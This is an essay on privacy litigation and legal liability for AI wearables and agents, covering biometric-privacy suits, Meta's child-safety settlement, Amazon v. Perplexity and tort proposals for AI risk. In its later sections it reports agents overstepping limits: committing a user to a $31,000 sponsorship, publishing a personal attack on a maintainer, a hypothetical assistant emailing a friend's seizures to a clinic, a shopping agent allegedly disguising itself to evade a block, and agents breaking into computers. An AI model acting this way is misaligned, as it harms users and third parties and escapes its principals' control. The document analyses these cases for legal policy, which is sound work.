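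*On the Difficulties of Incentivizing Online Privacy through Transparency* (2018), a German study, compared private persuasion with new rules. Researchers wrote to health insurers about security and tracking on their websites. Two sites removed all third-party content after the messages, and 19 did so in a later period when new legal requirements applied. The researchers could not separate the law's effect from that of time passing. They also noted that regulation sets only a minimum and gives companies no reason to exceed it.

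Liability could give companies a reason to collect less data, because a company that halves its violations also halves what it could owe. But consent often removes the liability altogether, so a company that has obtained consent gains little by collecting less.

### The case for private suits

Private lawsuits don't require an agency budget or an official willing to act. Illinois lawyers were suing at their own risk while Texas left its biometric law unused, and bystanders' lawyers have acted over smart glasses when the FTC has not. Private lawyers also don't need to worry about a company's friends in government.

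Lawsuits also make internal evidence public. The Alexa litigation revealed how often the devices wake by mistake, and the Facebook case revealed that the software scanned about three quarters of the faces in photos. Germany's federal network agency, by contrast, refused to show journalists its records on Meta's glasses. Less evidence comes out when a company settles early. Apple settled the Siri case before a trial could examine what it knew.

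Damages grow with the number of people affected, so a popular product carries a larger risk than an obscure one. A fixed fine soon becomes trivial for a growing company. The GDPR deals with this by tying its maximum fine to revenue, but a regulator still has to decide to impose it.

Companies' lobbying is perhaps the best evidence that they fear these suits. Scholz, in *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law*, observed that companies could accept much of what a federal privacy law might require. The private right of action was one of two main obstacles to passing such a law, along with whether it should override state law. Companies would be unlikely to fight so hard over who may enforce the rules if private plaintiffs made no difference. However, they may fear the legal bills more than the design changes.

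### The case against private suits

The payments are small for the largest companies. Meta's $650 million Illinois settlement equals a little over a day of its 2025 revenue. A company can treat such sums as a cost of doing business, particularly if the feature makes money for ten years before the company has to pay.

Lawyers take a large share of settlement money. *Who Benefits from BIPA*, a study of eight consumer settlements by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found that each law firm received an average of $11.5 million per case, while individuals received $506. This compares a whole firm with one class member, and Facebook's class as a whole received more than five times what its lawyers did. The fees matter more when a settlement puts no limits on the company's conduct, as in the Google Assistant case, where the lawyers are getting a third of the fund.

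A company can also add a consent screen instead of redesigning its product, which may satisfy the court while letting the company collect nearly as much data as before. People generally ignore privacy policies and click "I agree" to almost any request, according to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a study of online advertising. At Facebook, however, well over half of daily users had not opted in to face recognition when the company shut the system down. An opt-in can therefore protect many users if the feature is off by default, but it cannot protect bystanders, who never see the screen.

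Small firms bear costs that BIPA's supporters rarely had in mind. Chamber of Progress found that 88% of BIPA suits were disputes between employers and workers over time clocks. Fensom and colleagues' figure is 58%, but it covers only federal courts, and workers often sue in state courts. The Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that BIPA gives businesses no chance to correct a mistake before someone sues. A bakery that forgot a consent form faces the same minimum damages as a company that scans strangers' faces. Giving businesses a short time to correct mistakes would help the bakery, but it would also let a smart glasses maker take faceprints until the first complaint.

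Unpredictable suits can also make defendants pay over weak claims. Andrew Coffman, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, expected the "vast majority" of healthcare providers sued over pixels to win early dismissal. The rest could face demands for a few million dollars, and that risk was driving providers to change. The threat protected patients, but it may also have led some hospitals to give up harmless tools.

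Large awards also lead legislators to narrow the law. Illinois did so in 2024, 18 months after *Cothron*, and businesses have campaigned to narrow CIPA in California. Courts have also become less favorable to plaintiffs. In *Identifiable to Whom?*, Ferrero (2025) writes that the Illinois legislature, the Illinois Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit all sided with BIPA defendants in 2023 and 2024, largely for the first time.

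The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Zellmer v. Meta* matters most for bystanders. The plaintiff had never used Facebook, but friends had posted photos of him. He lost because the scan Facebook made of his face could not identify him. A maker of glasses could argue that scanning a stranger and finding no match is equally lawful. NameTag would have been harder to defend on this ground, since its code saved unmatched faces for later processing. Plaintiffs are still suing under BIPA. Pierson's *Illinois’ Newly Tamed Biometric Privacy Law Still Has Teeth* describes new kinds of suits against companies including Microsoft and Walmart.

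### What happens when insurers leave

A small company's exposure to these lawsuits depends on its insurance. Several years ago lawyers thought that ordinary cyber policies might cover the cost of defending a BIPA suit, according to National Law Review's *To Scan or Not to Scan*. In 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *West Bend Mutual v. Krishna Schaumburg Tan* that an insurer had to defend a tanning salon in such a suit under a general business policy. Many insurers have since explicitly excluded biometric claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

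An exclusion seems likely to make a company more careful, because the company must pay its own losses, but it can make a start-up less careful. The hypothetical pendant maker described earlier faced a worst case of $30 million in Illinois and a 10% chance of losing, so its expected loss was $3 million. If the company has only $5 million, it cannot lose more than that, and its expected loss falls to $500,000. A $1 million redesign that avoids making voiceprints would be worthwhile if the company could pay the full $30 million, but not if it has only $5 million.

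An insurer covering the full $30 million would have to charge for the whole risk, and could offer a lower premium to a maker that adopted the redesign. It would then act somewhat like a regulator, with its own money at stake. This works only if the insurer understands the device and sets the premium to match its risk. Charging every pendant maker the same premium would weaken the incentive to be careful. The founders may also care enough about their company's survival to redesign the product without an insurer's encouragement.

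### Meta's child-safety settlement

On August 26, 2026, eight days after the trial began, Meta settled suits in which state attorneys general accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them compulsively. The settlement changed product design far more than any of the privacy cases did. The states, which had sued in 2023, relied on the federal children's privacy law and on state consumer laws, including California's laws on false advertising and unfair competition, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

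Meta (2026) puts the deal's total at about $18 billion over ten years, of which $12.7 billion is unconditional. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying matching sums. California announced a total of up to $17 billion, probably because its list of participating states leaves out Texas. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that a federal judge quickly approved the deal with 29 of the states. The unconditional part alone is about 20 times the Illinois photo-tagging settlement, but spread over ten years it comes to about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

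The conduct terms are unusually specific:

- Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across both apps, and only a parent can lift it.
- The apps block teenagers by default between midnight and 6 a.m.
- Meta must hide the number of likes from teenagers and let them turn off autoplay.
- It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
- An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years.

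The legal theory explains much of the difference. A privacy plaintiff usually complains that a company did something without permission, which the company can address by asking for permission. The states complained that the product itself was harmful, which a consent screen would not have addressed. They also did not have to certify a class, and attorneys general have political reasons to want visible changes as well as money. Thousands of individuals and school districts added pressure by suing over similar harms. Their cases continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

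The settlement is also a compromise. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the daily limit and night block are guaranteed for only five years unless its rivals join. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, told Ortutay and colleagues that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". EPIC complained that the settlement did not change Meta's underlying data practices. Meta had introduced special accounts for teenagers in 2024, while the suit was pending, so it may have made some of the changes anyway.

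*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some critics argued the states had won concessions from Meta that could not have survived a constitutional challenge as a law or court order. If they are right, a settlement can require design changes that a legislature cannot. That might be useful for smart glasses, because a law restricting what people may film in public could also face a free-speech challenge. Settlements also let a few lawyers negotiate rules for millions of people without a vote.

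States could bring a similar case over AI wearables without waiting for a new privacy law. The consumer laws they used against Instagram also cover misleading claims about glasses "designed for privacy, controlled by you". An attorney general would not have to identify any bystanders to ask for a light that comes on whenever the camera does, blurring before a picture leaves the phone, and an auditor to check both.

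## What the cases imply for AI agents

The suits over AI wearables deal with what a device records and what its maker does with the recording. An AI agent, a system that takes actions for its user, can also act on what is recorded. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on liability for the harm agents cause, reports that personal agents already send messages for their users on WhatsApp, Slack and other services. If a pendant sent its recordings to such an agent, the agent could act on the words of someone who did not know the agent existed.

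### From the dinner table to the clinic

Suppose Ana, who lives in Los Angeles, wears a pendant whose assistant remembers conversations and can send email. Over dinner at her flat, her friend Ben tells her that he has started having seizures. The maker's servers transcribe the conversation, and the assistant files a note under Ben's name. A week later, Ana asks it to find out how long new patients with seizures wait at a local clinic. The assistant emails the clinic and includes Ben's name and symptoms. A receptionist who knows Ben's boss tells the boss about the seizures, and Ben, who drives a delivery van, loses $30,000 in pay.

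Ben has a strong claim over the recording, because section 632 of CIPA almost certainly protects a conversation between friends in a private flat. He could seek $5,000 from Ana, who wore the pendant. He could seek the same from the maker, which would argue that Ana did the recording and that it only supplied a tool. California courts have often rejected that defence, especially under the capability test. Ben's claim would be weaker if he had noticed the pendant and kept talking. He would have no claim over the recording in a state that requires only one party's consent, because Ana was a party to the conversation.

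It is harder to sue over the assistant's memory. If the dinner had taken place in Illinois and the assistant had recognised Ben by his voiceprint, the maker could owe him damages under BIPA. But BIPA protects his voiceprint, not the note about his seizures, and the assistant would not need a voiceprint to identify him if Ana had said his name. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it does not apply to Ana or to a company that sells pendants. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes closer to covering the note, since it protects people who are not a company's customers. But someone suing under it has to show an injury to their business or property, and a note that nobody has used does not cause such an injury.

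The email harms Ben most but gives him the weakest claims against Ana and the maker. The common-law claim for publicising private facts generally requires disclosure to the public, and the assistant emailed only one clinic. Intrusion upon seclusion concerns how someone obtained information, not where they sent it. The federal Wiretap Act forbids passing on the contents of an illegal recording, but Ana's recording was probably legal under federal law because she took part in the conversation. Ben could sue for negligence, though American courts seldom award damages for lost pay or distress unless someone has suffered physical injury or property damage. He would have a better claim if the assistant had misheard him, because a false statement can be defamatory even if only one person reads it.

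The clinic did nothing wrong by receiving an email, but the receptionist's remark probably broke medical confidentiality rules. Individuals cannot sue under HIPAA. Patients can sue under California's medical confidentiality law, but the clinic would reply that Ben was never its patient. Even so, his best chance of recovering his pay may be a claim against the clinic, even though it is the only one of the three that neither built nor used the assistant.

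### What made the privacy suits work

Facebook paid $650 million because it had run the same software on millions of faces, Illinois law set a fixed sum in damages for each person, the company's database showed whose face templates it held, and it had the money. An agent that records and remembers meets most of these conditions, but one that takes a single harmful action meets few of them.

| Condition | Recording and remembering | A one-off action |
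|---|---|---|
| Same act, many people | Yes, the same software records every guest | No, the message, the recipient and the harm all differ |
| Fixed sum per person | Yes for a recording (CIPA) or a voiceprint (BIPA), none for a remembered fact | None |
| Logs that prove it | Often, through transcripts and speaker labels | Good on what the agent did, poor on why |
| Defendant able to pay | Depends on the maker | Depends on which of several companies is at fault |

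This difference distorts the maker's incentives. Suppose 20,000 Californians own the pendant and each records three guests without consent. At $5,000 per guest, the maker could owe $300 million, and a 10% chance of losing makes the expected cost $30 million. Suppose also that one owner in 1,000 has an assistant that sends an email like the one about Ben, and each email costs its victim $30,000. The 20 emails do $600,000 of harm, but if only one victim in five manages to collect, the maker expects to pay $120,000. A prompt asking owners to approve any email that names another person might cost the maker $300,000 in programming and lost customers. The prompt would prevent twice that much harm, but the maker would save money by leaving it out.

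Yao describes two incidents that show how varied harm by agents can be. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A month earlier, a volunteer software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. Its operator had given it wide freedom and reportedly did not read the post before the agent published it.

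A class action could hardly combine these two cases, because one user lost money and the other victim was a stranger whose reputation suffered. In both, the people involved could reasonably disagree about whether the cause was a vague instruction, a badly designed product, or a flaw in the underlying model. Different companies may be responsible for each. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, describe a chain in which one company trains a model, another adapts it, and a third offers it to the public. They would match each company's duty to its role, which is sensible but lets each company blame the others.

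Juries may make this worse for victims. In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accident. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI, its user, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured it, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company.

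A small shift of blame to the victim can eliminate the damages in some states. If jurors found Ben 5% at fault for discussing his health near a pendant, he would receive $28,500 in a state that reduces damages in proportion to fault, but nothing in a state that still follows the old rule of contributory negligence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies and users who deploy AI carelessly jointly liable, so that Ben could collect the whole $28,500 from the maker even if Ana had no money. That would not restore the 5% he lost or help him under contributory negligence. The experiment shows that blame for an AI can shift to the victim, but a real trial may produce a different rate. The participants read short descriptions alone, without lawyers or other jurors, and the researchers had written scenarios in which the victim was partly at fault.

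### Amazon v. Perplexity

Ana's agreement with the pendant's maker cannot give the maker Ben's permission. AI agents create a similar conflict online when a user gives one access to their account on a website whose owner does not want the agent there.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow such products in its store. Browsers usually identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that revealed the agent. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome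 and of evading a block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string to get past the block. A string that reveals an agent alerts a website roughly as a recording light alerts a bystander, and in both cases the product's maker decides whether to give the signal.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley.

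The Ninth Circuit set that order aside on August 4 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The anti-hacking law applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the user's browser and never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether the customers' permission was enough.

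They were also wary because the statute is a criminal one. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling had held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. But the judges in that case had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers.

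In their ruling, the judges left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, "including tort claims", and what would happen if a company had more control over its agent. They added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

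Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint, the latest reported step in the case, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Users who sent Muse to the store got a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

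The makers of AI wearables will probably cite the August ruling because it treats the user as the one who acts and the company's software as a tool. It should help them less than they hope, because hacking law is about who entered a computer, and wiretap law is about who recorded or learned what people said. A company that receives screenshots without entering Amazon's servers may not be a hacker, but a company that receives Ben's words has obtained what he said, regardless of who switched on the microphone.

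Amazon can also enforce a refusal much more easily than Ben can. Its customers have accepted its terms, its engineers can block an agent, and it can afford to sue. Ben has no contract with Ana or the maker, and can only ask Ana to take the pendant off.

### Assigning responsibility for what an agent does

Much of the legal literature on AI agents is about which person or company should be responsible for them. Ayres and Balkin argue that because many legal rules depend on intention, which an AI program does not have, a company could escape those rules by replacing people with software. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the people behind it to an objective standard such as reasonable care. Users would be responsible for an agent much as employers are for their staff. Developers would be responsible for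 careless design and training, and companies that host agents for others would be responsible for risks a reasonable person would see.

Their presumption could help people whom a device records by accident, because it would treat false activations as intended when they happen at a known rate, as Alexa's do.

The proposal helps Ben less. If Ana had employed a human secretary who sent the same email, Ana might have to answer for any wrong the secretary committed, but courts would hardly recognise one indiscreet email as a wrong. Finding a person to hold responsible helps only when the act breaks a legal duty. California's AB 316 has the same limit. According to Yao, it prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system acted on its own. Ana and the maker could not blame the assistant, but Ben would still have to show that one of them had wronged him.

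Some scholars have suggested making AI agents legal persons that could be sued. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, conclude that attributing an agent's conduct to people and companies achieves the same practical results. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), adds that corporations, temples and other non-human legal persons have always worked through human officers whom the authorities could question and replace. Suing an agent that had no such officer and no money would not help Ben.

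Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on software, and proposes governing AI agents through inclusivity, visibility and liability, with liability shared among those who design, operate and use them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) objects that Kolt gives no technical means of achieving this and suggests using agency law to guide how companies train their agents. That would mostly protect users, because a human agent owes loyalty to the person they act for. An assistant trained to be perfectly loyal to its user would still owe other people very little.

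### Negligence and the approval step

Negligence requires a harm that someone could have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses UK law, points out that users often cannot predict the many decisions an agent makes after one instruction. Harms should become easier to foresee as the common failures of agents become well known. They are also easier for a maker to foresee than for a user, because a maker can see what goes wrong across all its customers.

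Yao offers a more specific test, based on the log of what the user asked for and what the agent did. A court would check whether the user had set a goal, whether the harmful step was a means to that goal, and whether it fell within the agent's permissions. It would also check whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary without asking, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting a third party. If an agent chose a harmful means to the user's goal, Yao would generally hold the agent's developer or provider responsible for not requiring approval. A user who had knowingly granted broad authority would share the blame. If an agent abandoned the goal altogether, the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

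Ben's case fits this test well. Ana set the goal and had given the assistant access to her email, and the message served that goal. But the message affected a third party, and the assistant sent it without asking. Under Yao's standard, the maker had a duty to make the assistant ask first.

The weakness is that the assistant would ask Ana, not Ben. If she approved the email without reading it closely, responsibility would shift towards her and Ben would be no better off. An owner who has to approve every message may also stop reading them, the same habituation that Meta cited over its recording light. A safer design for Ben would leave other people's names out of messages by default, since the clinic did not need his name to say how long its waiting list was.

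### Strict liability, fixed sums and logs

Under strict liability, Ben would not have to prove that anyone was careless. That is attractive in cases involving agents, because it may be impossible to find out why a model wrote a particular sentence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls strict liability workable for AI but considers private insurance a more efficient answer to unexpected losses, as it is for car accidents and medical bills. Insurance that victims buy would compensate some of them but give makers no reason to change, and few people would think to insure against harm from a friend's pendant. Strict liability also developed mainly for physical injuries, so legislators would have to extend it to disclosures like the one that led to Ben losing his shifts.

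Another route is unjust enrichment, which *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes alongside product liability. A court could make a company give up profits it had unfairly earned at someone else's expense. This claim fits what an agent remembers better than what it does. A maker that trained its models on guests' conversations has gained from them, and Ben would not have to show that he lost money. But the maker earned almost nothing from the email to the clinic, so it would have little profit to give up.

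Fixed statutory damages like those in the privacy cases work badly for agents when the harm is rare. At $5,000 for each email that discloses a stranger's illness, the pendant maker would pay at most $100,000 for its 20 emails, less than the $300,000 it would spend on the approval step. Ayres and Balkin discuss statutory damages only for copyright, where the maximum of $150,000 per work depends on wilful infringement, so they again look to whether the people who designed and used the system behaved reasonably.

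A legislature could instead base damages on the missing safeguard. At $50 for each pendant sold without an approval step, a maker that sold 20,000 would owe $1 million and would have reason to add the step. But legislators would then have to specify the safeguard, the kind of judgment that supporters of liability want to leave to companies. Buyers who had suffered no harm would also struggle to show standing in federal court.

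Logs would help under any of these rules. Yao would require tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals, and would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records were missing. Otherwise a maker could protect itself by recording as little as possible about what its agents do.

In a wearable, though, a complete log is a privacy problem. The record that explains the email to the clinic would include Ben's remark about his seizures. Privacy law has pushed companies to keep less data: Facebook had to delete face templates, and Granola advertises that it does not save audio. A narrower log could record that the assistant used a note about another person, when it sent the message, and whether Ana approved it, without storing what Ben said. That would be enough to prove that the assistant never asked for approval, but not to settle whether it had misheard Ben.

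Insurers would want such records too. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from an agent's observed behaviour and the setting in which a customer uses it. If that worked, premiums could depend on whether an assistant asked before sending. Compulsory insurance would also protect victims of a start-up with no money, but only if insurers agreed to sell the cover, and they have been adding exclusions.

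### Harm that money cannot undo

Damages are paid after the harm, and $30,000 would not make Ben's boss forget what the receptionist said. This objection is much stronger for agents that could cause deaths or damage essential services. Nguyen and colleagues mention that agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

The damages a company expects to pay can change what it does, as when Amazon kept face recognition off its doorbells in Illinois. The Clearview cases showed that this deterrent stops working once the damages exceed what the company owns. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the extreme hypothetical of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its maker and exceed any plausible insurance.

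In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases that they can afford and that involve the same kind of failure. A company with $10 billion might run a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so it expects to pay $1 million. If a smaller accident of the same kind has a one in five chance of happening first, punitive damages of $5 billion in that case would raise the company's expected payment to about $1 billion. If the chance of an early accident is one in 100, the award would have to be $100 billion, ten times what the company has.

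The proposal therefore needs both smaller accidents that warn of larger ones and defendants who can pay. In a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil combined the punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, and the required coverage would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Weil concedes in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works badly for catastrophes that give no warning. It also cannot make a leading laboratory pay for the harm done when its rivals rush to catch up. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil suggests basing punitive damages on how closely the two are linked, but a jury would find that very hard to estimate.

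Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung draw the opposite lesson and treat tort law as a stopgap until regulators act. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that AI companies do not bear the full cost of the risks they create. The privacy cases support each side for a different kind of harm. Private suits became expensive for Facebook when Illinois law had set damages for its conduct, but no law sets damages for the pendant's email. The argument for rules in advance is stronger still for an agent whose first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it.

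One way to act before the harm is to build the rules into the agent. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that companies should design agents to obey the law, even when a user asks for something illegal. In California such an assistant should have asked for Ben's consent before recording dinner, but in a state with one-party consent it could have recorded him without asking him, remembered his illness and written to the clinic while obeying every law that applied to it.
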